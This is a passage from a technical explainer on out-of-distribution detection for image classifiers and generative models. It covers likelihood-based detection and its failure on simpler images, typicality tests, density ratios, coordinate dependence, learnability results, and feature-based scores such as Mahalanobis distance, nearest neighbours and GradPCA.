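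The manifold's lower dimension helps density estimation less. If developers knew the manifold exactly, its dimension m could replace d in the convergence rate. Halving the error would then take 19 times as much data at m = 13, 181 times at m = 26 and about 3,400 times at m = 43. These values of m are the highest estimates by Pope and colleagues for the three collections. At m = 152, it would take 550 billion times as much data. Covering the manifold with cells is no easier, since two intervals along each of 26 axes make 67 million cells, more than a thousand for every training image in CIFAR-10.

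Distances are more useful if the images have a low intrinsic dimension, particularly if they also form clusters. But in simulations by Beyer and colleagues, most of the contrast between near and far points had disappeared by 10 to 20 dimensions, and most estimates of the intrinsic dimension of photographs are higher than that.

A low intrinsic dimension alone does not reduce the number of examples needed for their convex hull to enclose new points. That number depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. Balestriero and colleagues sampled points from a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions, and the number of examples needed still grew exponentially with the number of those dimensions. When they kept Gaussian data in a flat four-dimensional space, adding further dimensions around it did not change the number needed. Image manifolds are curved,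 as averaging two photographs shows. The average lies inside the hull by definition, but it looks like a double exposure rather than an ordinary photograph.

All of these gains also depend on knowing where the manifold is. Developers have to learn this from the same examples, and Pope and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension. In practice, the description of the manifold comes from a trained network, which has the usual limits outside its training data. The data may also not lie on a single manifold, since the diffusion-based estimates of intrinsic dimension differ by a factor of about two between digits.

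An input can lie on the manifold of natural images and still be unlike the training data. If a system is trained on road images, measuring distance from this manifold can expose random noise, but not a photograph of a kitchen. To reject the kitchen, the system's monitor has to estimate which part of the manifold the training data cover, and that region still has tens of dimensions or more.

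## Why a density estimate does not settle what is out of distribution

Kernel density estimates need far too much data in thousands of dimensions. Deep generative models, which are neural networks that learn to produce new images resembling their training images, work much better with so many dimensions. Several kinds also give a density for any image, which researchers usually call its likelihood. If these likelihoods were reliable, developers could use the density level set from the first section and reject every input with a low likelihood.

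### How a generative model scores an image

A normalizing flow is the easiest kind of generative model to follow. It is an invertible function f that converts an image x into a list z of equally many numbers. Training adjusts f until the converted training images resemble draws from a standard Gaussian. Running f backwards on fresh Gaussian noise then produces a new image. The likelihood follows from the rule for changing variables:

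log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|,

where p_Z is the Gaussian density and the determinant is the factor by which f stretches volume near x. With a single number and f(x) = 2x, for example, the density at x = 0 is 2 × 0.399 = 0.798, because the inputs lie twice as close together as the Gaussian numbers they turn into.

Training maximises the average log-likelihood of the training images. The total probability is always one, so raising the density on those images lowers it elsewhere. Unfamiliar images should therefore get low likelihoods, and the idea of rejecting them for that reason goes back at least to a 1994 paper by Bishop.

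### House numbers in a model of animals and vehicles

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this idea with Glow, a normalizing flow. They trained one model on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures of animals and vehicles, and gave it photographs of house numbers from SVHN. They trained another on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and gave it handwritten digits from MNIST.

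They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) / d, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255. Lower numbers mean higher likelihood, and a model that spread its density evenly over all possible images would give each image 8 bits per dimension.

| Training set | New images from the same set | Images from the other set | The other set, under a model trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) | 2.057 |
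| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) | 1.262 |

Both models gave the unfamiliar images the higher likelihood. For the model trained on CIFAR-10, the gap averages 1.075 bits per value, or about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in an image. The model therefore gives a typical house-number image a density about 10^994 times that of a typical new CIFAR-10 image.

Unfamiliarity does lower an image's likelihood. House numbers take 0.33 bits more to encode under the CIFAR-10 model than under a model trained on house numbers. But they are much simpler than the CIFAR-10 pictures, and take 1.41 bits less even when each set has its own model. Likelihood depends on both familiarity and simplicity, and here simplicity has the larger effect. Images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10,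 so the method worked in that direction.

Nalisnick and colleagues also found the same reversal in a PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from those before it, and in a variational autoencoder, which describes an image through a smaller set of hidden variables. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows did not help. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it. These models are now old, but Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, found the reversal in diffusion models too.

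### Two early explanations

Nalisnick and colleagues proposed that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with about the same average pixel values but less variation around them. A model that is a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions shows the effect. If unfamiliar inputs have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate instead of 1, the average of −x²/2 is −0.125 instead of −0.5. This gain of 0.375 per coordinate makes their typical density about 10^500 times that of samples from the model itself.

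In the real images, SVHN's variance is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. The derivation uses a rough approximation and covers only flows that stretch volume equally everywhere, but it correctly predicted that moving all pixel values towards mid-grey would raise the likelihood.

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* attributes the failure to flows learning correlations between neighbouring pixels, along with general-purpose transformations that are not specific to the training images. Neighbouring pixels are easy to predict in any smooth picture, whatever it shows. Changing the flow's layers can make it depend more on content, but *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) points out that such changes improved detection while worsening the likelihoods. A model that describes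 the training images better is therefore not necessarily a better detector.

### Typicality tests

Samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie in a thin shell far from the peak of the density, so a density can be suspiciously high as well as suspiciously low. A typicality test rejects both. Its score is

|−log p(x) − Ĥ|,

where Ĥ is the average of −log p over the training images. For CIFAR-10 that average is 3.386 bits per dimension, and house numbers are a full bit below it.

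The test cannot detect an unfamiliar image with an ordinary likelihood, and such images are easy to make. A constant image takes 0.589 bits, while uniformly random pixels take at least 8 on average under any model, so gradually mixing random pixels into a constant image will take it past the ordinary value of 3.386.

Zhang and colleagues also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice. Suppose 100 independent digits are each 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. Typical sequences contain about 75 ones. The sequence of 100 ones is not typical, yet it is 3^25, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 ones. Replacing one of those sequences in the typical set with the sequence of 100 ones gives a set of the same size and slightly higher probability. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore give no reason to reject the sequence of 100 ones.

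Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also start from the difference between the typical set and the region of high density. As Zhang and colleagues describe the test, a function learns to turn training images into white noise, and the test rejects any input that the function does not turn into white noise. Zhang and colleagues accept that such tests can help, but think they help by compensating for errors in the model.

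### Dividing out simplicity

The other repairs try to separate familiarity from simplicity. Ren and colleagues (2019) trained a second model, the background model, on randomly altered copies of the training images. The alterations damage the content but preserve much of the general statistics. The score is

log p(x) − log p_B(x),

where p_B is the background density. Whatever makes an image easy for both models cancels out.

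Serrà and colleagues (2020) replaced the background model with an ordinary image compressor. A compressor that stores an image in L(x) bits implicitly gives it a probability of 2^(−L(x)), so the score becomes log₂ p(x) + L(x). A CIFAR-10 picture takes about 10,600 bits under Glow, and a house number takes about 7,300. If a compressor needed 14,000 bits for the picture and 9,000 for the house number (invented figures), the scores would be 3,400 and 1,700, so the familiar picture would again score higher.

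Kamkari and colleagues observe that flows and diffusion models never generate images like the out-of-distribution ones to which they assign high density. This can happen because the probability of a region is roughly its density multiplied by its volume, so a region can have very high density and almost no probability if its volume is tiny.

They illustrate this with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The first has standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller standard deviation ε in the third. The second has only a small share δ of the probability, with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The density at the centre of the second is about δσ/ε times the density at the centre of the first. With σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁷, it is ten times as high, although only one sample in a million comes from the second Gaussian.

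This also explains why the reversal occurs with simpler images but not with more complex ones. Simple images have fewer degrees of freedom, so a model can assign high density around them while giving them almost no total probability. If it assigned such high density around more complex images, it would start to generate them.

Their method therefore estimates the model's intrinsic dimension near each input. For a flow, they count the independent directions in which small changes to z noticeably change the image. For a diffusion model, they adapt the method of Stanczuk and colleagues. The monitor rejects an input if either its likelihood or the intrinsic dimension near it is low. Kamkari and colleagues compared this rule with the other repairs on the same trained flows. The table gives the AUROC, which for a single score is the probability that a random in-distribution image gets a better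 score than a random image from the other set. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Score | FashionMNIST model, MNIST images | CIFAR-10 model, SVHN images | CIFAR-10 model, CelebA faces | SVHN model, CIFAR-10 images | SVHN model, CelebA faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.666 | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 | 0.099 |
| Complexity correction | 0.939 | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 | 0.639 |
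| Likelihood and intrinsic dimension | 0.951 | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 | 0.996 |

The likelihood ratio and the complexity correction help with some of the reversed pairs but do worse on pairs that likelihood alone separated almost perfectly. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports the same pattern for a variational autoencoder trained on FashionMNIST. The complexity correction raised the AUROC for MNIST from 0.165 to 0.932 but lowered it from 1.000 to 0.490 for random noise. Noise is the hardest kind of image to compress, so the correction adds the most to the scores of images that likelihood alone rejects most clearly. Both comparisons come from papers that propose a competing method, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

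Adding the intrinsic dimension avoids the losses on easy pairs, but the score for faces, 0.655, is still poor. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because many settings of the two thresholds give the same false exclusion rate, and the AUROC in the table uses whichever setting catches the most unfamiliar images. A developer without such images cannot make that choice. Kamkari and colleagues ask for tests on more kinds of data before anyone uses the method alone.

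### The same data in other coordinates

All these repairs assume that something is wrong with the model or with how developers use it. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even the exact density would not be enough, because a density depends on how the data are written down. If an invertible function f turns x into z, then for a single number

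p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|.

Flows rely on this same rule, applied in the opposite direction. The density falls where f spreads inputs apart and rises where it squeezes them together, even though the inputs themselves stay the same.

Suppose vehicles pass a sensor at speeds v between 10 and 100 km/h, with density 0.434/v. A second sensor records the time in minutes, t = 60/v, that each vehicle takes to cover a kilometre. Either number can be calculated from the other, so both sensors supply the same information. The change-of-variables rule gives t a density of 0.434/t.

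| Recorded quantity | Density at 10 km/h | Density at 100 km/h | Rejected at a 5% false exclusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in km/h | 0.043 | 0.0043 | Vehicles faster than 89 km/h |
| Minutes per kilometre | 0.072 | 0.72 | Vehicles slower than 11 km/h |
| log₁₀ of the speed | 1 | 1 | No basis for a choice |

The density is exact for both sensors and their false exclusion rates are the same, but one rejects the fastest vehicles and the other the slowest. If speed is recorded as its logarithm, the density is the same everywhere, so a typicality test accepts every vehicle.

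Le Lan and Dinh prove that such reorderings are always possible if the density is positive throughout a convex region. For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible change of coordinates, altering only one coordinate, after which the density equals that score at every point. In two or more dimensions, a suitable change can swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal input while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Converting the data to a standard Gaussian, as flows try to do, therefore does not solve the problem.

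Le Lan and Dinh point out that even ordinary pixel values are not neutral coordinates, because they reflect how manufacturers tuned the sensor and how software processed and shrank the image. In one of their examples, a few white pixels stand out in an almost black picture. The white pixels' values fall in such a narrow range that their density equals that of the black pixels, and a density threshold rejects a particular dark grey instead. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) constructs a similar failure, in which a change of variables brings the ordinary data close to the anomalies.

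A ratio of two densities avoids the problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor. But the developer then has to choose the second density, which means guessing how unfamiliar inputs are distributed. A plain density threshold also involves such a guess, since it is equivalent to a threshold on a ratio whose second density is uniform. The first sensor suits anomalies spread evenly over speeds, and the second suits anomalies spread evenly over travel times, so the developer makes an assumption about the anomalies by choosing what to record.

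### Is the model at fault?

Zhang and colleagues reply that inputs outside the support have zero density in any coordinates, so a perfect density estimate always ranks them below the training data. They consider it reasonable to assume that sampling from the CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce a house number. On that assumption, the high likelihood of house numbers must be an error in the model.

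A very small error in a density model can make it rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones. Suppose the training distribution gives equal probability to a million images, and a model wrongly moves 1% of the total probability to 10,000 unfamiliar images, spread evenly. Each unfamiliar image then has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and each familiar one has 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. The model ranks every unfamiliar image above every familiar one, although 99% of the images it generates are familiar. Its average −log p on familiar images rises by only about 0.01, from 13.82 to 13.83, which a developer checking the likelihood on held-out data would hardly notice. With only 100 unfamiliar images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough, and the average rises by 0.0001.

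Some experimental evidence supports this view. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to assign lower likelihood to particular unfamiliar images, and the likelihood it assigned to familiar ones remained high. The same kind of network can therefore represent a better solution than the one ordinary training produces.

Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the supports are separate, because even slight Gaussian noise in the images makes the density positive everywhere. Noise does have this effect, but it matters little for house numbers. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one grey level, and a house number differs from every possible noise-free CIFAR-10 picture by at least 50 levels in 1,000 of its values. Its density is then more than 10^500,000 times lower than that of a typical picture, so any sensible cut-off would reject it even though its density is not zero. Kamkari and colleagues object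 to blaming a poor fit, but in their account the model's density is also wrong in a region of tiny volume.

Estimation error is therefore the more convincing explanation for images that are clearly of another kind. But the reply does not apply to rare but possible inputs, such as the fastest and slowest vehicles. These lie inside the support, where the choice of coordinates determines which of them a density threshold rejects.

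When the two distributions overlap, a more accurate density can make detection worse. Zhang and colleagues used a trained Glow model as the true density, so that it would be known, and sampled 40,000 images from it. They then briefly trained a second Glow on these images. The second model fit the images less well than the true density (3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45) but separated them better from celebrity faces (an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.96).

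### An outside distribution that defeats any detector

The more basic problem is that the developer does not know which distribution unfamiliar inputs will come from. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any score, there is some other distribution on which a detector using that score does no better than guessing.

The proof is short. Let s be the score and P the training distribution, and assume that different inputs from P can share a score, as usually happens when thousands of pixel values become one number. Draw x from P, compute t = s(x), and replace x with one fixed input r(t) that also has the score t. Let Q be the distribution of the results. Q differs from P because it contains only one input for each score. But the scores themselves have not changed, so for every threshold c

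Q(s(x) > c) = P(s(x) > c).

The detector rejects inputs from Q exactly as often as inputs from P, so it does no better than a detector that ignores the input and rejects 5% at random.

In the temperature example of the first section, the score depended only on how far a reading was from the mean of 15 °C. If a faulty thermometer turned every reading below 15 into one equally far above it, so that 11 became 19, the monitor would still reject 5% of readings.

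This theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because the working thermometer could have given any reading that the faulty one gives. Only statistics over many readings could reveal the fault. But a detector can also fail on inputs that the training distribution could never produce. If it accepts any region outside the training distribution's support, it detects no inputs from a distribution confined to that region.

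If the developer knows the density q of the unfamiliar inputs, the ratio p(x)/q(x) gives the best possible test at every false exclusion rate. Without knowing q, a change that improves the test on some unfamiliar inputs can make it worse on others. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) therefore aims to find the support instead, since an input outside it is unfamiliar whatever its source. But a finite sample does not determine the support without further assumptions, as the first section explained.

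### When detection can be learned

Learning theory can make those assumptions explicit. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) consider an algorithm trained only on in-distribution examples. They fix a set of possible situations, each with a training distribution and an outside distribution. They call detection learnable if one algorithm approaches the best achievable error in every situation as the number of examples grows, with the same guaranteed rate for all of them.

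If the collection contains every possible situation, detection is not learnable, because the two distributions may overlap. Ruling out overlap does not always make it learnable. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. The set of possible digital images is finite, but for CIFAR-10 it contains 256^3,072, or about 10^7,398, pictures. We can therefore infer little from finiteness alone about how well a detector can learn from 50,000 training images.

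They also show that detection can be learnable for narrower collections, including one with only finitely many possible training distributions. They conclude that detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones clearly differ from the training images in both content and style, but that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish two kinds of guarantee. Under uniform learnability, developers can state in advance how many examples will be enough. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm always produces a good detector eventually, but the number of examples it needs depends on the unknown distribution, and developers cannot set a limit on it in advance.

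| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| The supports do not overlap | No | No |
| The supports are more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the training support has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities is smooth | Yes | Yes, if the training support has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and the training support is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
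| As above, and the training distribution has a density | Yes | No, even with a maximum width |

The first row strengthens the earlier result and disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The others show which kinds of extra knowledge help.

If there is a known gap of τ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, no unfamiliar input can be within τ of a training example, so the algorithm accepts everything within that distance and rejects the rest. This is the Devroye–Wise estimator again, but its radius now comes from an assumption about the unfamiliar inputs. A smoothness assumption helps in a similar way. If the training density is c at some point and can change by at most C per unit of distance, every point closer than c/C has positive density and is therefore inside the support.

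For a convex support, the algorithm accepts the convex hull of the examples. This can fail if nearly all the probability lies on the edge of a disc, because new points on the edge are almost always outside the hull of the old ones. Requiring the distribution to have a density rules out that case. But a distribution with a density can still concentrate its probability arbitrarily close to the edge, so no fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution.

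### Which assumptions a developer can check

Each CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 255, so the maximum width, meaning the largest possible Euclidean distance between two pictures, is 255 × √3,072, or about 14,100.

The region that images occupy is not convex, as the earlier example of averaging two photographs showed. Convexity is more plausible for a region described by a few declared parameters, provided that the rules linking them do not exclude points between allowed ones.

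No finite sample can confirm that a distribution has a density, let alone a smooth one with a known smoothness constant. If real images lie exactly on a low-dimensional manifold, they have no density in pixel space.

The gap τ depends on inputs that the developer has not seen. Known examples of unfamiliar inputs can show that a proposed gap is too large, but not that it is small enough for inputs nobody thought of. Zhang and colleagues likewise call their weaker assumption, that the supports do not overlap, untestable.

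Even a correct gap may be of little use in many dimensions. A square with sides of 10τ can be divided into 225 cells small enough that any two points in the same cell are within τ of each other. With k cells and n training examples, the expected probability that a new example from the same distribution falls in a cell with no training examples is at most k/(2.718n), so about 1,700 training examples keep it below 5% for the square. The same calculation for a cube with 26 dimensions, Pope and colleagues' highest estimate for CIFAR-10, gives about 10^45 examples. Real data may need far fewer if they occupy only a few of the cells, but the calculation does not guarantee that they do.

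Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties that the worst cases lack. For example, they expect a clear gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the internal representation of a suitably trained network. A developer can measure that gap for known kinds of unfamiliar input but can only assume its size for unknown kinds.

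## Describing the data through a network's internal features

Many monitors rely on the gap that Garov and Chaudhuri expect inside a suitably trained network. Developers pass each training image through a trained network, record the activations and describe the resulting cloud of points rather than the images themselves.

The activations usually come from the last hidden layer. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, this layer gives 2,048 numbers per image. The final layer combines them into one score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training pulls the activations for images of the same class together so that the final layer can separate the classes. This clustering helps methods based on distance. Distances tend to become alike in many dimensions, but Beyer and colleagues found that tight clusters are one exception.

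### Distance to the class averages

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes each class by the average of its features, and all classes by one shared covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together around those averages. The method has four steps, in which f(x) denotes the features of an input x.

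1. Run the N training images through the network and record f(xᵢ) for each.
2. Average the features of each class c to get μ_c.
3. Compute the shared covariance S = (1/N) · Σ (f(xᵢ) − μ_c)(f(xᵢ) − μ_c)ᵀ, where the sum is over all training images and μ_c is the average of the class that image i belongs to.
4. For a new input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class average and keep the smallest:

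D²(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

The monitor rejects the input if D² exceeds the threshold.

Suppose two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. For a class centred at (0, 0), the squared distance of a point (a, b) is (a² + b² − 1.6ab)/0.36. The last column below assumes that the features are Gaussian.

| Point | Ordinary distance from the average | D² | Share of the class with a larger D² |
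|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 4.4 | 11% |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 10 | 0.7% |

The point (1, −1) is half as far from the average as (2, 2) but much more unusual, because the two features normally rise and fall together. For a false exclusion rate of 5%, the threshold on squared distance is 5.99, so the monitor accepts (2, 2) and rejects (1, −1). Adding a second class centred at (4, 0) doesn't change either decision, because the squared distances to that class are 40 for (2, 2) and 14.4 for (1, −1), both above the threshold.

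Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption by pointing out that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. This is only a hint, because other distributions lead to the same form. The calculation does show what the distance adds to the probabilities. Take a single feature with variance 1 and two equally common classes centred at −1 and 1. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is

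[(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²] / 2 = 2x.

The squared terms cancel. At x = 10, the classifier gives the second class a probability close to 1, even though x is nine standard deviations from that class's mean. The Mahalanobis distance keeps the squared term, so it is large.

For ResNet-50 and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, developers have to store 1,000 averages and a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix. Together these contain about 6.2 million numbers, or 25 MB, however many training images there are. If developers transform the averages in advance, a query takes about 6.2 million multiplications, compared with roughly 4 billion for running the network.

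Lee and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, using images of house numbers from SVHN as the unfamiliar inputs. At a false exclusion rate of 5%, the distance detected 54.5% of the SVHN images, compared with 32.5% for an older rule that rejects an image if its highest class probability is low. Two additions raised the method's detection rate to 96.4%. The first changes every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, which separated the two kinds of image further. The second computes the distance at several layers and takes a weighted sum.

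### Distance to the k-th nearest training example

A shared covariance assumes that every class has the same elliptical shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, make no assumption about shape and compare the input with individual training examples, as nearest-neighbour methods do for measured parameters. They first scale every feature vector to length one,

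z = f(x) / ‖f(x)‖,

and store the result for each training image. For a new input z*, they sort the stored vectors by distance and use the distance to the k-th vector in the list as the OOD score:

r_k(z*) = ‖z* − z₍ₖ₎‖.

With k = 50, for example, an input passes only if at least 50 training images lie within the threshold distance.

After vectors are scaled to unit length, the distance between two of them depends only on the angle θ between them and equals √(2 − 2 cos θ). An angle of 10° gives 0.17 and a right angle gives 1.41. The vectors (1, 1) and (10, 10) become identical, so the method loses any information in their original lengths.

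Storing ResNet-50 features for all 1.2 million ImageNet training images takes about 2.5 billion numbers, or 10 GB, roughly 400 times as much as the Mahalanobis method needs. An exact search takes about 2.5 billion multiplications per query. Sun and colleagues point out that approximate search takes only milliseconds even with billions of images. But Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), who benchmarked about 40 detection methods in *OpenOOD v1.5*, list the nearest-neighbour score among those that can increase running time by orders of magnitude. They also warn that attackers may be able to extract private information from the stored features.

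### GradPCA and the support

Both scores measure how close an input is to dense parts of the training data. GradPCA is instead designed to identify the support, which Seleznova and colleagues define as the set of inputs where the training density is greater than zero.

GradPCA uses gradients instead of activations. An input's gradient lists how fast a single output number, such as the highest class score, would change if each of the network's parameters changed. In well-trained classifiers, inputs of the same class have similar gradients, so the gradients of inputs like the training data lie close to a flat space with no more dimensions than there are classes.

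1. Average the gradients of each class and subtract the overall average.
2. Apply principal component analysis to these class averages and keep enough directions to account for 99% of their variation.
3. For a new input, subtract the overall average from its gradient to get g, and compute s = ‖Pg‖ / ‖g‖, where P projects onto the directions kept.
4. Reject the input if s is below the threshold.

Suppose the network has three parameters and the familiar gradients lie in the plane of the first two. A gradient of (3, 4, 0) scores 1. A gradient of (3, 4, 12) has length 13, but the part inside the plane has length 5, so it scores 5/13, or about 0.38. Developers need to store about one vector per class, and they can limit the calculation to the parameters of one layer. In the researchers' setup, GradPCA processed more than 100 ImageNet images per second.

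Seleznova and colleagues prove that if the flat space is known exactly, any input whose gradient is not contained in it lies outside the support. If such an input were in the support, very similar inputs would have positive probability and their gradients would also fall outside the space, which contradicts the assumption that the space contains the gradients of familiar inputs. The proof does not cover inputs with a score of 1, which may also be unfamiliar.

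In practice developers have to estimate the space. The guarantee then covers only inputs with

s² < 1 − 2ε / (λ − ε),

where λ is the spread of the familiar gradients along the weakest direction of the true space, and ε is the largest possible error in the estimated covariance matrix. If ε is a tenth of λ, s² has to be below 0.78. If it is a third of λ, no input qualifies. Nobody can calculate ε without knowing the true covariance, so the guarantee explains why the method can work but does not certify individual rejections.

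### Feature collapse

Training rewards a classifier for separating the given classes. If some property of the input does not help with that, the network may discard it, and inputs that differ only in that property then get the same features. Researchers call this feature collapse.

Suppose each input consists of two measurements and the first alone separates the classes. A network whose only feature is the first measurement can do the task perfectly. If the second measurement was always between 0 and 1 in training, an input where it is 100 is outside the training data. But if the first measurement is ordinary, the feature is too, and so is every score computed from it, whichever method is used to describe the training data's features.

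*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) shows the same effect with real images. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), and it reached an accuracy of 0.95. When they gave it pictures of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats' features, because training had never required the network to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

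Researchers have tried several remedies, and OpenOOD compares some of them. It divides its unfamiliar images into near sets, which resemble the training images, and far sets, which differ more obviously. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the near sets show other everyday objects, while the far sets include images of house numbers.

One remedy is to use earlier layers, which have discarded less information. This worked well for Lee and colleagues, but in OpenOOD the multi-layer version did worse than the single-layer version on every benchmark. For CIFAR-10, its AUROC on near sets was 0.604, compared with 0.842 for the single-layer version. Zhang, Yang and colleagues include Lee and colleagues among researchers who used test images to choose settings, which may explain part of the difference.

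Another approach is to give the network an extra task that needs more features, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. On CIFAR-10, this produced the best near result of any method trained without outside images, 0.927. But on CIFAR-100 it scored 0.764, below the 0.803 of the simple rule based on the highest class probability.

Developers can also train on examples of unfamiliar images, a technique called outlier exposure. It raised the near result on CIFAR-100 to 0.883, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training outliers and one of the test sets. In an experiment by Li and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the technique also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed.

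Features from large pretrained models have the best record. A network that has learned to distinguish many kinds of things tends to represent more of their properties. Seleznova and colleagues compared two CIFAR-100 classifiers with matched accuracy, one pretrained on a large general collection and the other trained from scratch. Detection with the nearest-neighbour score averaged 0.922 for the pretrained network and 0.839 for the other. The Mahalanobis distance gave 0.907 and 0.837, and the highest class probability gave 0.821 for both. The architectures also differed, so pretraining may not account for the whole gain. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found a similar advantage for DINOv2, a network trained on a large collection of unlabelled images.

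Pretraining also changes which inputs are out of distribution. SSB-hard, one of OpenOOD's near-OOD sets for ImageNet, takes its 980 categories from the larger collection ImageNet-21K. A network pretrained on ImageNet-21K may have learned those categories. The images are then outside the final classifier's training data but not outside that of the network that supplies its features.

### The criticism by Li and colleagues

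Li and colleagues argue that feature distances and class probabilities do not tell a developer whether an input comes from a different distribution, and that better scores and larger networks cannot fix this. A distance in feature space measures whether the input has unusual features, and a class probability measures whether its classification among the known classes is uncertain. Neither is a reliable sign of a different distribution, because inputs from the training distribution can also have unusual features or uncertain classifications, and some inputs from elsewhere have neither.

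Li and colleagues tested how much of the error comes from information missing from the features. Using four networks trained on ImageNet, they trained a linear classifier to separate features of ImageNet images from features of unfamiliar images. Even with examples of unfamiliar images, which a real monitor would not have, the classifier could not clearly separate the harder sets. This shows that the features overlap a lot. Li and colleagues go too far in calling the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method, because a linear classifier can miss differences that a curved boundary would find.

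Errors also arise because most features are irrelevant to any particular kind of unfamiliar input. When the researchers used the unfamiliar images to choose which principal components to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the components that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so a developer cannot choose them in advance.

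Even using the fitted covariance matrix can make detection worse. With ResNet-50 features, detection improved steadily as Li and colleagues moved from the fitted covariance to the identity matrix, which reduces the method to ordinary distance. Lee and colleagues had found the opposite on CIFAR-10. The choice of matrix can reverse a decision. In the two-feature example above, ordinary distance would make (2, 2) the more suspicious point.

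Class probabilities can also fail to distinguish out-of-distribution inputs. Networks are less certain about ordinary ImageNet photographs that show several objects, and the AUROC for separating these photographs from images of unknown categories was only about 0.6. Conversely, networks were about as certain about pictures of striped textures as about familiar images. The problem also occurs with text. A language model that classified the relationship between paired sentences with an accuracy of 0.963 accepted more than 90% of examples from two other text datasets, at a false exclusion rate of 5%.

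An alternative is to add an "anything else" class, but how well this works depends on the examples used to train it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

The no-free-lunch theorem in the previous section shows that no method can recognise inputs from every possible outside distribution. Li and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but this also requires an assumption about that other distribution. Any usable monitor therefore measures something narrower than whether an input is out-of-distribution, but developers can still test how often it fails on the kinds of input they expect.

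Newer evidence also suggests that large models discard less than the first experiment implies. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories and tested eight models that match images to written labels. When they supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, the models wrongly accepted 13.8% of the images on average, and the best model accepted 6.0%. When they instead supplied names that a language model had guessed beforehand, the average was 58.6%. These models evidently retain the relevant differences, but the developer doesn't know which ones to look for. The results support Li and colleagues on this second point.

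### Results for near and far inputs

The boundary between near and far test sets is partly a convention. In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), near sets differ from the training data only in content, while far sets also differ clearly in appearance. ImageNet's categories vary so much that this distinction is hard to apply, so Zhang, Yang and colleagues grouped its test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. This is partly why ImageNet's near sets are harder than its far sets.

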